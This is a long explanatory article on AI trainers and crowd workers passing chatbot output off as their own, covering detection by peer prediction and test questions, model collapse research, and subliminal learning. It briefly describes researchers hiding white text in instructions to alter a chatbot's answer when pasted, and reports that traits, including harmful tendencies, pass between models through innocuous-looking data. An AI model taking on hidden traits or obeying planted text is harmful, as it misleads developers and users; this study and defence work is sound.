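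Nearly all of the 44 had expected some workers to use LLMs, and 31 had taken precautions. Of those, 21 warned workers against it and 19 added attention checks, which are questions that catch people who aren't reading. Ten disabled copying and pasting, and six used CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The two most common precautions were also the easiest to get around, because a chatbot user can ignore a warning, and an attention check may not stop somebody who reads the questions and then has a chatbot write the answers.

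When they found suspicious answers, 25 of the 44 researchers excluded them from the data, 17 rejected the submissions, 17 blocked the workers and 13 took no action. A researcher who isn't sure can drop an answer and still pay for it, so that an innocent worker isn't penalized. Vendors could do the same with doubtful texts and dismiss workers only when they have better evidence, but they would then pay some chatbot users for work they can't sell.

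## How copied ratings can be detected when there is no text to inspect

Text detectors work best on passages of a few hundred words, but a rating may be a single number or a yes or no. A 6 copied from ChatGPT looks the same as a 6 that a rater chose after reading two replies carefully.

Response times may not reveal copying either. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers tagged quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. On the New York conversations, workers without help averaged 54 seconds per annotation, while those who saw GPT-4's suggested tags took 66 to 79. They probably spent some of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were. Still, a rater who consults a chatbot and then thinks about its answer may be no faster than an honest one.

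A buyer can still look for evidence of copying in the answers themselves. One answer isn't enough, but it can help to compare a worker's answers to many questions with other people's.

### Why agreement can reward copying

The usual quality check is to give several workers the same question and distrust those who often disagree with the rest. This catches people who click at random, but it can fail badly with people who copy from a chatbot, because two workers who use the same chatbot will agree nearly all the time.

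Suppose workers answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a comment is toxic, and we look only at the questions that a popular LLM answers with "yes". Honest workers answer "yes" to 70% of these, and two honest workers agree on 80%. A worker who copies the LLM answers "yes" to all of them, so she agrees with an honest worker on 70% and with another copier on 100%.

If one in ten of her peers also copies a chatbot's ratings, a copier's agreement with her peers averages 73%, against 79% for an honest worker. If four in ten copy, the copier averages 82% and the honest worker 76%. On these questions, copiers agree with their peers more than honest workers do once copiers make up more than a quarter of the workforce.

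Copying a chatbot may even improve a worker's score when the vendor compares workers with experts. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 political science studies and had 13 LLMs and 165 crowd workers do the same. Recent LLMs agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with the researchers substantially less. If a vendor had ranked those crowd workers by agreement with the researchers, anyone who copied a recent LLM would have been near the top.

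### A score that sets the chatbot's answer aside

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, is an economic method for judging answers that nobody can check. It rewards a worker according to how well her answer predicts that of a randomly chosen peer. If everyone else is honest, she does best by being honest too. But *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that workers may earn at least as much if they all give uninformative answers.

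Later versions subtract the agreement that two workers would show on unrelated questions. If honest workers call 5% of comments toxic, someone who always answers "not toxic" agrees with them 95% of the time. She agrees with them just as often when the buyer compares her answer to one comment with their answers to another, so she scores zero. A copier still scores well, because her answers change from question to question much as honest answers do.

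In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025), Zhang, Pang and colleagues adapted the method to deal with copiers. The buyer has an LLM answer the same questions, groups the questions by the LLM's answer, and compares workers' answers only within each group. Everyone who copied that LLM gave the same answer throughout a group, so copying earns no more than always answering "not toxic".

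In words, a worker's score within a group is how often she agrees with a peer on the same question, minus how often her answer to one question matches the peer's answer to another. Her final score averages the groups, weighted by their size:

S_i = Σ_k P(Z = k) × [P(X_i(q) = X_j(q) | Z = k) − P(X_i(q) = X_j(q′) | Z = k)]

Here X_i(q) is worker i's answer to question q, j is the peer, Z is the LLM's answer, and q and q′ are two questions to which the LLM gave the same answer k. On a rating scale, two answers count as agreement if they occur together on the same question more often than their separate frequencies would predict, so even a 3 and a 4 may count.

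In the "yes" group from the example, two honest workers would agree by chance on 58% of unrelated questions (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

| Pair of workers | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 80% | 58% | 0.22 |
| A copier and an honest worker | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Copiers no longer score higher when there are more of them. An honest worker's score still falls when many of her peers copy, though, because she gets nothing when paired with a copier. If four in ten of her peers copy, her score drops to 0.13, which is above the copiers' zero. A worker who copies a random half of her answers and does the rest herself would score 0.11 with honest peers.

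The buyer needs many answers to detect these differences. With one random comparison per question, chance typically shifts a score by about 0.14 in either direction after 20 questions, which is too much to confidently distinguish a score of 0.22 from zero. After 180 questions, the typical shift is about 0.05.

### What the method assumes and how well it worked

The questions must be similar enough to treat as random draws from one pool, and at least two people must answer each one. The buyer also needs an LLM whose answers resemble the copied ones. Most importantly, honest workers must share something that the LLM lacks. Once the buyer accounts for the LLM's answer, the answers of two honest workers must be more closely related than those of two copiers or of a copier and an honest worker.

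Zhang and colleagues tested this on two sets of human labels. In the first, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The second was preference data, in which people recruited on Prolific compared 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale. The researchers had five LLMs answer the same questions: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, and small models from Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

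The condition held except on the preference data, where two sets of GPT-4 answers shared more information than two people's answers did (0.256 versus 0.225 on the researchers' measure), even after the researchers had accounted for a third set from GPT-4. This can happen because an LLM doesn't always give the same answer when asked twice, so a copier's answers vary within a group and can still match another copier's.

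To test whether the score could find cheaters, the researchers replaced some of the original workers with simulated cheaters. Up to a fifth copied an LLM, up to a fifth answered at random, and up to a fifth nearly always gave the most common answer. For the tests in which the copiers used GPT-4, the table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, which would be 50% if the score were no better than guessing.

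| Method | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 66% | 80% | 60% | 65% |
| Agreement minus agreement across questions | 84% | 92% | 89% | 70% |
| Agreement only on answers that differ from the LLM's | 75% | 92% | 89% | 70% |
| Estimating each worker's error rates | 81% | 89% | 85% | 68% |
| Score of Zhang and colleagues | 85% | 94% | 91% | 85% |

The new score did slightly better than the other methods on the comments and much better on preferences, which matter more for training chatbots. It was also more consistent. On the preference data, it fell to 77% or less in one trial in ten, while the other methods fell to 45% or less, which is worse than guessing, about as often. But when the copiers used GPT-3.5-Turbo on the preference data, estimating error rates gave 96% and the new score gave 91%.

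Even at 85% accuracy, a cheater outscores an honest worker about one time in seven, so a low score, like a flag from a text detector, isn't enough to justify dismissing someone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original workers may also have been cheating, so the real accuracy could differ from the simulated one.

In nearly all cases, having LLM answers for half the questions was enough for the buyer to beat the version that ignores the LLM.

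### When the worker uses another chatbot

The buyer usually doesn't know which chatbot a worker is using. Suppose the buyer sorts the questions by one LLM's answers, but the worker copies a different LLM. In the "yes" group, this second LLM says "yes" to 80% of the questions and agrees with honest workers on 72%. Chance agreement is 62%, so the worker scores 0.10 against an honest worker. Two workers who both copy the second LLM agree on every question, and chance agreement is 68%, so they score 0.32. The honest pair scores 0.22, so the score could favour copiers if enough of them used the same unexpected chatbot.

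Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a worker's score separately with each LLM that workers might use, and keeping the lowest result. An honest worker should score reasonably well every time, while a copier should score badly when the buyer tests the LLM she copied from. The method worked well when simulated copiers chose between two LLMs and the buyer had answers from both. Zhang and colleagues also argue that if every copier used a different LLM, their ratings would have less in common, and older methods would detect them as outliers.

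That argument is weaker if chatbots make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models on two large collections of test results. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other. Both figures are about twice the rate expected by chance, or more. More accurate models had more errors in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

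Shared mistakes also help the buyer, who can compare a trainer's ratings with those of one good LLM even if the trainer used a different one. However, both of these studies used questions with correct answers, and models may differ more in which of two decent replies they prefer.

### When the worker mixes her judgement with the chatbot's

The guarantee that honesty scores best covers workers who copy some answers and do others themselves. Under the conditions that held in the tests, it doesn't cover workers who form their own view of a question and then combine it with the chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which two such workers score higher than two honest ones, but they consider such strategies complex and unrealistic.

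It seems quite natural for a rater to read both replies, make up her mind, ask a chatbot to check, and sometimes change her answer. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, workers strongly tended to adopt the LLM's suggestions, although they were free to reject them all.

Suppose that when a rater thinks the answer is "no" but the LLM's answer is "yes", she switches to "yes" half the time. She now answers "yes" to 85% of the questions in the "yes" group and agrees with honest peers on 75%, when chance agreement would be 64%. Her score is 0.11. A worker who copied a random half of her answers would get the same score, so it can't distinguish a rater who did all the reading from one who skipped half of it.

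An honest worker can also score badly, either because her opinions happen to match the LLM's or because her taste is unusual and she rarely agrees with anyone. Dismissing people with low scores could make preference data less varied, even if it removed some copied ratings.

Copying is harder to detect with better models, because honest workers' answers have less in common beyond what the LLM's answers already capture. The five LLMs in the tests are old by now, and Nakamura and colleagues' findings suggest that newer ones answer more like people. The method can still work with these newer models. If honest workers agreed with the LLM on 80% of the "yes" group, and also with each other on 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and an honest worker would still score 0.12. Distinguishing 0.12 from zero takes between three and four times as many questions as distinguishing 0.22 from zero.

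### Test questions with known answers

A buyer can also mix in questions it already knows the answers to. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied how to choose them for preference data, where most questions have no single right answer. They recommend pairs of replies where one is clearly better, but which look like the rest of the work so that nobody can spot the test. A buyer can find candidates by picking the pairs for which a reward model is most confident. On most of six data sets, the reward model they used agreed with people on over 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident.

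The researchers suggest using a few tens to a hundred such questions and paying a bonus to workers who do well on them. Adding more questions helps less than one would expect from ordinary statistics, because a worker who knows the test is very accurate can do just enough work to pass.

They also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Some got hidden test questions, and others got obvious ones that told them which option to select. Success on the hidden questions better predicted how accurately people answered the other questions.

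These questions should be good at exposing people who click at random, but someone copying a chatbot's ratings would probably pass. When a reward model predicts with high confidence which reply is better, a good chatbot will usually pick the same one. Ordinary attention checks have the same problem. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) reports that a simple AI agent built by Westwood in 2025 passed 99.8% of them.

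To catch copiers, a buyer needs questions that people get right and chatbots get wrong. Suppose honest raters miss such a question 20% of the time and copiers miss it 90% of the time. If the buyer includes five of these questions and flags anyone who misses at least four, it catches about 92% of copiers and wrongly flags 0.7% of honest raters, assuming the misses are independent. Because chatbots share the mistakes described above, one set of questions would detect copying from several of them. But the buyer would have to keep replacing the questions, and trainers already find it hard to come up with requests that defeat the latest models.

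### What buyers and vendors do

Some researchers who buy ratings have used simpler measures. The appendix of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a project in which people chose between two AI-written research plans. After catching one participant using an LLM in a pilot, the researchers added warnings and invisible white text to the instructions. Anyone who pasted the whole document into a chatbot would also paste the hidden text, which could alter the chatbot's answer. A worker who typed out the question or photographed the screen would avoid it. The researchers also told the annotation service they had hired to enforce a strict ban on LLMs.

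*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, required raters to explain every choice in writing. An LLM flagged vague explanations, and the researchers removed raters after a manual review confirmed their work was poor. Raters saw an AI-generated comparison of the two replies only after submitting their own answers, which they could then revise. A vendor could use the same arrangement to offer AI help to people like Carol, who started out using AI to check her work, and still have a record of the answers they gave before seeing it.

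It isn't clear whether any data vendor uses peer prediction. Liu and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, wrote in 2025 that the industry relied on an honour code or on laborious checks by experts. Mercor didn't tell 404 Media how it detects misuse, so its methods could include peer prediction.

An AI developer could calculate the score without the vendor's help, as long as the data shows which worker gave each rating. The main expense is paying a second person to answer the same question. If the developer did this for only one question in ten, a worker would have to rate 1,800 questions before the developer had 180 to compare.

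## Whether the practice could cause model collapse

Mark Lee, a researcher at the University of Birmingham, told New Scientist that outright collapse was probably not happening. According to HuffPost Greece, he said research had shown that AI models collapse when developers train them on AI-generated material, and that their abilities then decline dramatically. He called this a worst case and said a model avoids collapse if even 10% of the data comes from people.

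Model collapse is a loss of variety and accuracy in models that developers train repeatedly on the output of other models. Lee's summary is fair but incomplete. Whether 10% is enough depends a lot on what happens to the older data and on how one defines collapse.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The effect also appears in a bell curve, which is much simpler than a language model. A bell curve is defined by just its centre and its variance, which measures how widely values spread around the centre. Suppose we measure the heights of 100 people and fit a curve to them. We then draw 100 made-up heights from that curve, fit a new curve to those alone, and repeat the process.

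With the usual way of fitting, the expected variance falls by 1% each round because we measure the spread from the sample's own average, which lies slightly closer to the sample than the true centre does. After 100 rounds, only 37% of the original variance is left (0.99^100). That figure is an average over many repetitions, and a few runs with unusually high variance pull it up. A typical run keeps about 13%.

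Dividing by 99 instead of 100 makes the variance right on average, but the variance in a single run still tends to shrink because equal percentage falls and rises don't cancel out. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that even with this corrected formula, the variance goes to zero over repeated rounds. The expected error also grows without limit, because the centre keeps drifting.

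Rare cases in text disappear in much the same way. Suppose three of 10,000 case files concern a rare disease, and a model learns these proportions perfectly. When it writes 10,000 new files, there is a 5% chance that none of them mentions the disease. For a disease with a single file, the chance is 37%. If none does, a later model trained only on the new files cannot recover the disease. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the number of rounds it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

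Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases "early collapse". In "late collapse", the model's output barely resembles the original data and is usually much less varied.

Lee's 10% works well in the bell-curve example. If ten of the 100 heights in each round are fresh measurements of real people, the expected variance settles at about 95% of the original, however many rounds we run. The curve's centre still drifts, but only within limits, and it estimates the true average about as accurately as 20 real heights would. That is much less accurate than using 100 real heights, but more accurate than using only the ten new ones, because the made-up heights carry over some information from earlier real ones.

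### Throwing the old data away or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues also tried this with a language model, and their experiment may well be the source of Lee's figure. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into short blocks and had the model write a continuation of each one, producing an artificial collection of the same size. They trained the next model on that collection, and so on for nine generations.

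The researchers measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has when it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had brought perplexity down from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained without any original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a prompt about English church towers, the first model produced a muddled answer about architecture, and the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

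In a second version, each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and performance got only slightly worse. This supports Lee's view, but the models in the second version also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the 10% may not be the only reason performance held up. Shumailov and colleagues also still describe the outcome as model collapse, because the models increasingly produced the most predictable kinds of text and made strange new errors.

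Both versions discard most of the original data after the first round, which real developers have no reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with adding to it. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. The next model's error rose each round when the new collection replaced the previous one, but stayed level or fell when they added it to all the earlier data.

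Accumulating text gave later models more to learn from, so the researchers also tried replacing the stories with increasingly large amounts of purely synthetic text. Performance still declined, though more slowly. Keeping the old stories therefore protected the models beyond the benefit of having more text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written these "real" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed set of original text, even if a model wrote it.

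In a similar test with an image model, the error rose gradually as synthetic pictures accumulated, even though the original photographs of faces were kept. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories largely disappeared.

The bell curve shows why accumulation helps so much. If we add each round's 100 made-up heights to the pile and fit the curve to all of it, the second batch is half of the pile, the third is a third of it, and so on. The error that each batch adds to the centre shrinks with the square of its share:

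1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64

The squared error therefore ends up about 64% above its level after the first fit, and the variance settles at about 98% of the original, even though nobody measures another real person. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) is named after this sum. If each batch instead replaces the last, every early round adds about as much error as the first one did.

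### Small shares of synthetic data

A result from the same year seems to contradict all this. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, report that collapse can happen when as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic. They studied linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from several inputs. With plenty of data, the error is approximately:

error = σ² × d/n + p² × c²

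The first part is the ordinary error, which depends on the noise in the data (σ²) and the number of inputs (d) and shrinks as the number of examples (n) grows. In the second part, p is the share of examples that are synthetic, and c² is the average squared gap between the synthetic source's answers and the right ones. More data doesn't reduce this second part, so the total error eventually stops falling.

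Because the formula squares p, a 1% share of synthetic data leaves only a ten-thousandth of the error that wholly synthetic data would leave. For a problem with 100 inputs, and with σ² and c² both equal to 1, the permanent error from 1% synthetic data matches the ordinary error only once there are a million examples. At 10%, the two match at 10,000 examples. So "as little as 1%" is correct in the limit, but a developer might never notice the effect.

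The same formula counts against Lee's claim. If 90% of the data is synthetic, p² is 0.81, so the human 10% removes only 19% of the permanent error. The bell curve gave a much better result because its made-up heights are wrong in a different direction each time, and because the curve that produces them also benefits from the real heights. In the regression, the synthetic source makes the same mistake every time, and all the damage happens in a single round of training, without a loop.

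Dohmatob and colleagues also tested language models, using a version of GPT-2 to write stories that other models learned from. The synthetic stories slowed the models' improvement as they trained on more text. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but they inferred that from the theory.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Under three of them, a model has collapsed if its error jumps, rises at all, or grows without limit. Under another three, it has collapsed if variety shrinks towards nothing, rare cases drop out, or distinct kinds of example vanish or blur together. Under the last two, it has collapsed if it produces things that the real data would never contain, or if extra data helps less than it should.

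Researchers have disagreed about whether the same result counts as model collapse. An earlier team trained an image model on a growing mixture of real and synthetic faces, and the model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same graph showed that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

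Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic failure in models pretrained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic text. They expect some rare cases to disappear, but can't say how many. Two of the four researchers, Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so the two papers' conclusions are not independent.

### What research since then has settled

Turgeman and Tirer (2026) made the hopeful result considerably stronger in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. They studied a bell curve fitted to a growing pool of real and synthetic samples that nobody can tell apart, which is closer to a vendor's position than the older experiments were. They proved that the fitted curve converges to the true one if real data make up any fixed share of the new samples, however small. The real share can even shrink towards zero, if it does so slowly enough.

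"Eventually" can be a very long time, however. Their formula for the squared error of the centre gives these figures:

| Synthetic share of new data | Growth in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About 1,000,000,000,000,000 times |

As long as people supply more than half of the new data, synthetic samples increase the error by a roughly constant factor but don't change how fast it falls as data is added. If people supply only Lee's 10%, the error still falls, but the developer needs 32 times as much data to get the improvement that doubling the data would bring if all of it were real.

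Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on small photographs. When every round included some real images, the generator always stayed better than it was at the start. Without real images, it never improved, but it didn't get steadily worse either. When the synthetic share was high, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict.

In *Lost in Retraining*, Marsili and Roudi (2025) showed that a large family of simple statistical models always collapses when each model learns, by the standard method, only from its predecessor's output. They also showed that one outside data point may be enough to prevent the collapse. Live Science described this as a single human-made data point in an AI's training data.

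The bell curve example supports this claim but also shows how little it guarantees. With one fresh real height among the 100 in each round, the expected variance stops falling at about 66% of the original. But the curve then estimates the centre only about as well as three real heights would, far fewer than the 100 a developer would have paid for.

Other recent work is more pessimistic. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), small fixed proportions of real data don't seem to be enough to prevent collapse, and more human data is needed than earlier research implied. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that accumulating data prevents collapse under standard assumptions, but they also constructed admittedly artificial cases in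 which it happens arbitrarily fast.

Much of this disagreement is still about what "collapse" means. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field has no general definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) says a model has collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the model behind Turgeman and Tirer's curve for 90% synthetic data has collapsed, although it gets closer to the truth in the long run.

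#### Filtering and checking

Researchers agree more about the value of knowing which data are synthetic. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, when 90 to 95% of a million samples are synthetic, discarding all the synthetic ones helps as much as having about a thousand times more real data. The gain is small when people supply most of the data.

A developer who can tell real data from synthetic may still want to keep the synthetic data. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, worked out how much weight to give each kind. If every round of training has equal amounts of both, the best weight for the real data is about 62%, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. When estimating the centre of a bell curve, this weighting makes the squared error 38% smaller than using that round's real data alone, because the synthetic samples retain some information from earlier rounds.

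Checking can also make synthetic data better than the model's unchecked output. Suppose a model writes 100 short programs and 60 of them work. A test passes 57 of the working programs and four of the faulty ones. The next model then learns from 61 programs, of which 93% work. The test adds information the first model didn't have, much as a new human example would. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) examines this approach in the short term and over many rounds. The long run matters because a checker that keeps making the same mistake will skew the data the same way each round.

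Developers use synthetic data on purpose. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe for training a language model on only synthetic data. But when trainers outsource their work to chatbots, the developer doesn't know which data are synthetic, so it can't weight or check them accordingly.

### Whether AI trainers close the loop

AI trainers produce very little text compared with the amount used in pretraining. If the roughly 30,000 professionals who work for Mercor each week wrote 500 words an hour for ten hours a week, they would produce about 8 billion words a year. That is about 10 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that developers use to measure text. Meta's Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. Even if one developer bought all of Mercor's output for a year and added it to a dataset that size, it would make up less than 0.1% of the total.

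That comparison makes the practice look safer than it is. Developers mostly use trainers' work in fine-tuning, where the data sets are much smaller and people may have been expected to write every example. Adding the data late in training doesn't by itself protect a model, since Shumailov and colleagues got their results by fine-tuning.

But the human share would still be high. Based on the studies of crowd workers, chatbots plausibly produce between 5% and 30% of trainers' written work. Even at 30%, people would supply the other 70%, well above the 10% that Lee's condition requires and the 50% at which Turgeman and Tirer's results start to deteriorate.

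The human share of new training data can be much lower on a narrow subject than the project's average. If a vendor has only two specialists in a rare disease and both get their case files from ChatGPT, none of the new files on that disease are written by humans. The model may still know the disease from pretraining, but it would learn how to handle such a case from examples written by another chatbot. Early collapse, the loss of rare cases, is therefore easier to imagine here than late collapse.

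Collapse also needs many rounds of copying. The closest case would be OpenAI, if its contractors use ChatGPT. A contractor would submit ChatGPT's answer, OpenAI would train the next version on it, and another contractor would submit an answer from that version. But plenty of human material enters in each round. Many contractors do their own work, reviewers reject some of the rest, and raters on Project Lily respond to messages from real users. The human text from pretraining also remains part of the training data.

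Even with no real data, collapse would take a while. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so one round of training a month would have made about 48 rounds by now. A bell curve refitted each round to 100 samples from the previous curve would have kept 62% of its variance on average. With 10,000 samples a round, it would have kept 99.5%. A language model isn't a bell curve, and Shumailov and colleagues saw damage within a few generations, but they gave each generation little or no human text.

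Even this loop is missing when trainers use one developer's chatbot to work on another developer's model. If someone uses ChatGPT on a project for Google, ChatGPT's habits pass to Google's model in one step. This is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, except that neither company has chosen it. If Google's model then wrote answers for a trainer on an OpenAI project, the habits could pass back. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies such unintended exchanges, and notes that few researchers had looked at the long-term effects even of deliberate training on other models' outputs. An industry-wide loop is possible in principle, but trainers would add less to it than chatbot text published on the web.

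### A lighthouse keeper called Elias Thorne

When Cox reported the dismissals on OpenAI projects, he wrote that some AI models already show signs of model collapse. As evidence, he linked to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, which describes a study by Sil Hamilton and David Mimno of Cornell University. They used five prompts to collect 20,000 stories from chatbots made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. More than 88% of the stories contained words from a list of 11, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara and the occupations of lighthouse keeper and clockmaker. The chatbots differed little from one another.

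This is striking evidence of sameness, but not of model collapse. Showing collapse would require comparing successive generations of a model, finding that variety had fallen, and tracing the fall to synthetic training data. The study, as 404 Media describes it, compares different companies' chatbots. IFLScience calls the pattern mode collapse, which is different from model collapse and means that a chatbot keeps returning to the same few answers. Training on human ratings could cause this without any synthetic text, if raters reliably prefer a certain kind of gentle story.

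According to Gizmodo, the researchers point to data sets that many AI companies have used as a possible cause. One is WildChat, a collection of millions of conversations between people and a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5. The researchers also suspect that training chatbots to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content made safe figures like Elias unusually prominent. If WildChat is the cause, many models have picked up one older model's habits through a single round of copying.

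This matters for AI trainers because a trainer who has a chatbot write her stories could pass Elias on in this way. Elias has also appeared in self-published books and on fake news sites that later models may learn from. The story shows how a loop might begin, but not that one has been making models worse.

Other supposed signs of collapse are weaker evidence. Skai's *Τα μοντέλα AI θα αρχίσουν να «κανιβαλίζουν» τον εαυτό τους*, a Greek report that draws on Live Science, says nobody has yet observed full collapse in a working AI system. It suggests that invented information and increasingly inaccurate or colourless answers are mild symptoms. But ChatGPT invented facts from its release, when it had hardly any chatbot text to learn from.

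### Whether "collapse" is the right name

Lee was right that collapse is a worst case, and it probably isn't happening. His 10% threshold is a reasonable rule of thumb for avoiding the most dramatic failures, but a poor guide to how much human data a developer needs for a good model. The exact threshold hardly matters when trainers outsource work to chatbots, because people almost certainly do far more than a tenth of the work, and developers keep their older data.

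The main risk is therefore better called contamination than collapse. A trainer who submits ChatGPT's work passes on its mistakes and habits the first time a developer trains on it, without repeated rounds of copying. The word "contamination" also suggests a more useful remedy, because a developer who feared collapse could keep its old data, buy more from people and consider the problem solved, even if a third of the "professional" case files it bought came from a chatbot.

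## What chatbot-made examples and ratings do to a model

When a trainer submits a chatbot's answer as her own, the developer unknowingly distils that chatbot. The effect depends on the type of data. A model imitates written examples, a reward model learns from ratings what counts as a good answer, and a developer uses test questions to decide which model is better.

### Written examples

During fine-tuning, a model can't separate what the developer wanted it to learn from anything else in the examples. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug and the trainer misses the error, the model learns the wrong dose from what looks like a doctor's answer. It also learns the chatbot's habits, such as ending every reply with an offer of more help.

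Copied mistakes do the most harm when a developer is trying to fix a weakness in its model. Suppose the model is poor at organic chemistry, and the developer pays a vendor to supply chemists. Different chatbots tend to make the same mistakes, so a chemist who passes the questions to one may send back the same errors the chemists were hired to correct.

A model easily picks up the style of another model when it is trained on that model's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. They then trained a classifier to identify, from a small model's answers alone, which of the three had supplied its training data. The classifier was right 82% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing.

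#### More facts, less variety

The 2023 experiments on Prolific give some idea of what a buyer gets. Veselovsky and colleagues compared pairs of summaries of the same medical abstract by finding the longest series of words that appeared in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, "Children who got the vaccine had no higher risk" and "Vaccinated children had no higher risk of autism" share "children had no higher risk". That is five of the nine words in the first and five of the eight in the second, for a score of about 59%.

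Summaries that the classifier labelled as machine-made scored 45.6% on average, compared with 27.1% for those it labelled as human. But the ones labelled machine-made also kept more of the words that carried an abstract's essential facts, 40.1% compared with 31.2%.

Some of the similarity may come from the sorting, because the classifier had learned to pick out text that resembled ChatGPT's. The result on key facts is more reliable, because it also held when the researchers identified chatbot users by their own admissions, or by timing and traces of pasting.

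A developer who needed one good summary would therefore have done better with a chatbot's. But developers who buy thousands of examples also want variety, and a fairly small share of chatbot work can reduce it. Suppose no hero's name appears in more than 2% of the stories that trainers write themselves, but a chatbot calls its hero Elias in 20% of its stories. If chatbots write 30% of the collection, Elias appears in 6% of all the stories and the most popular human choice in 1.4%. A model trained on the collection would use Elias more than any other name, although people wrote 70% of the stories.

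### Traits that nobody can see in the text

A model can also pick up traits from text that shows no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe the method and repeat part of the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. The researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and they remove anything from its output that isn't a number. Then they fine-tune a second copy, the student, on those lists and ask it for its favourite animal.

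*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often after training on numbers from a teacher model that preferred owls. Cloud and colleagues found that harmful tendencies could also pass through numbers.

The repeat experiment broadly confirmed the effect, but the effect was uneven. When van der Weijden and colleagues tried politicians instead of animals, one model named Donald Trump in 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a model trained on ordinary numbers. Another model, Ministral 8B, hardly changed in any of the tests. The researchers also used a simple classifier to try to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, but it did barely better than guessing.

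The experiment by Gisler and colleagues is closer to what trainers do. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins, then had it paraphrase ordinary sentences, such as one about a software update. Another model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. A second copy of GPT-4.1 nano, fine-tuned on 10,000 of these paraphrases, chose dolphins 19 points more often than a copy fine-tuned on paraphrases written without that instruction. The increase was 18 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was 11 points for eagles and 2 to 3 points for wolves and elephants. The result for owls was too uncertain to show whether there was an effect.

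#### The need for a shared base

The usual explanation is that the teacher and student start from the same set of numbers. Giving the teacher a new preference slightly shifts its behaviour, even on tasks unrelated to animals. Training the student to imitate the teacher's output moves the student's numbers in a similar direction, so the student picks up the preference too. A student with different starting numbers can learn the same output without the same shift.

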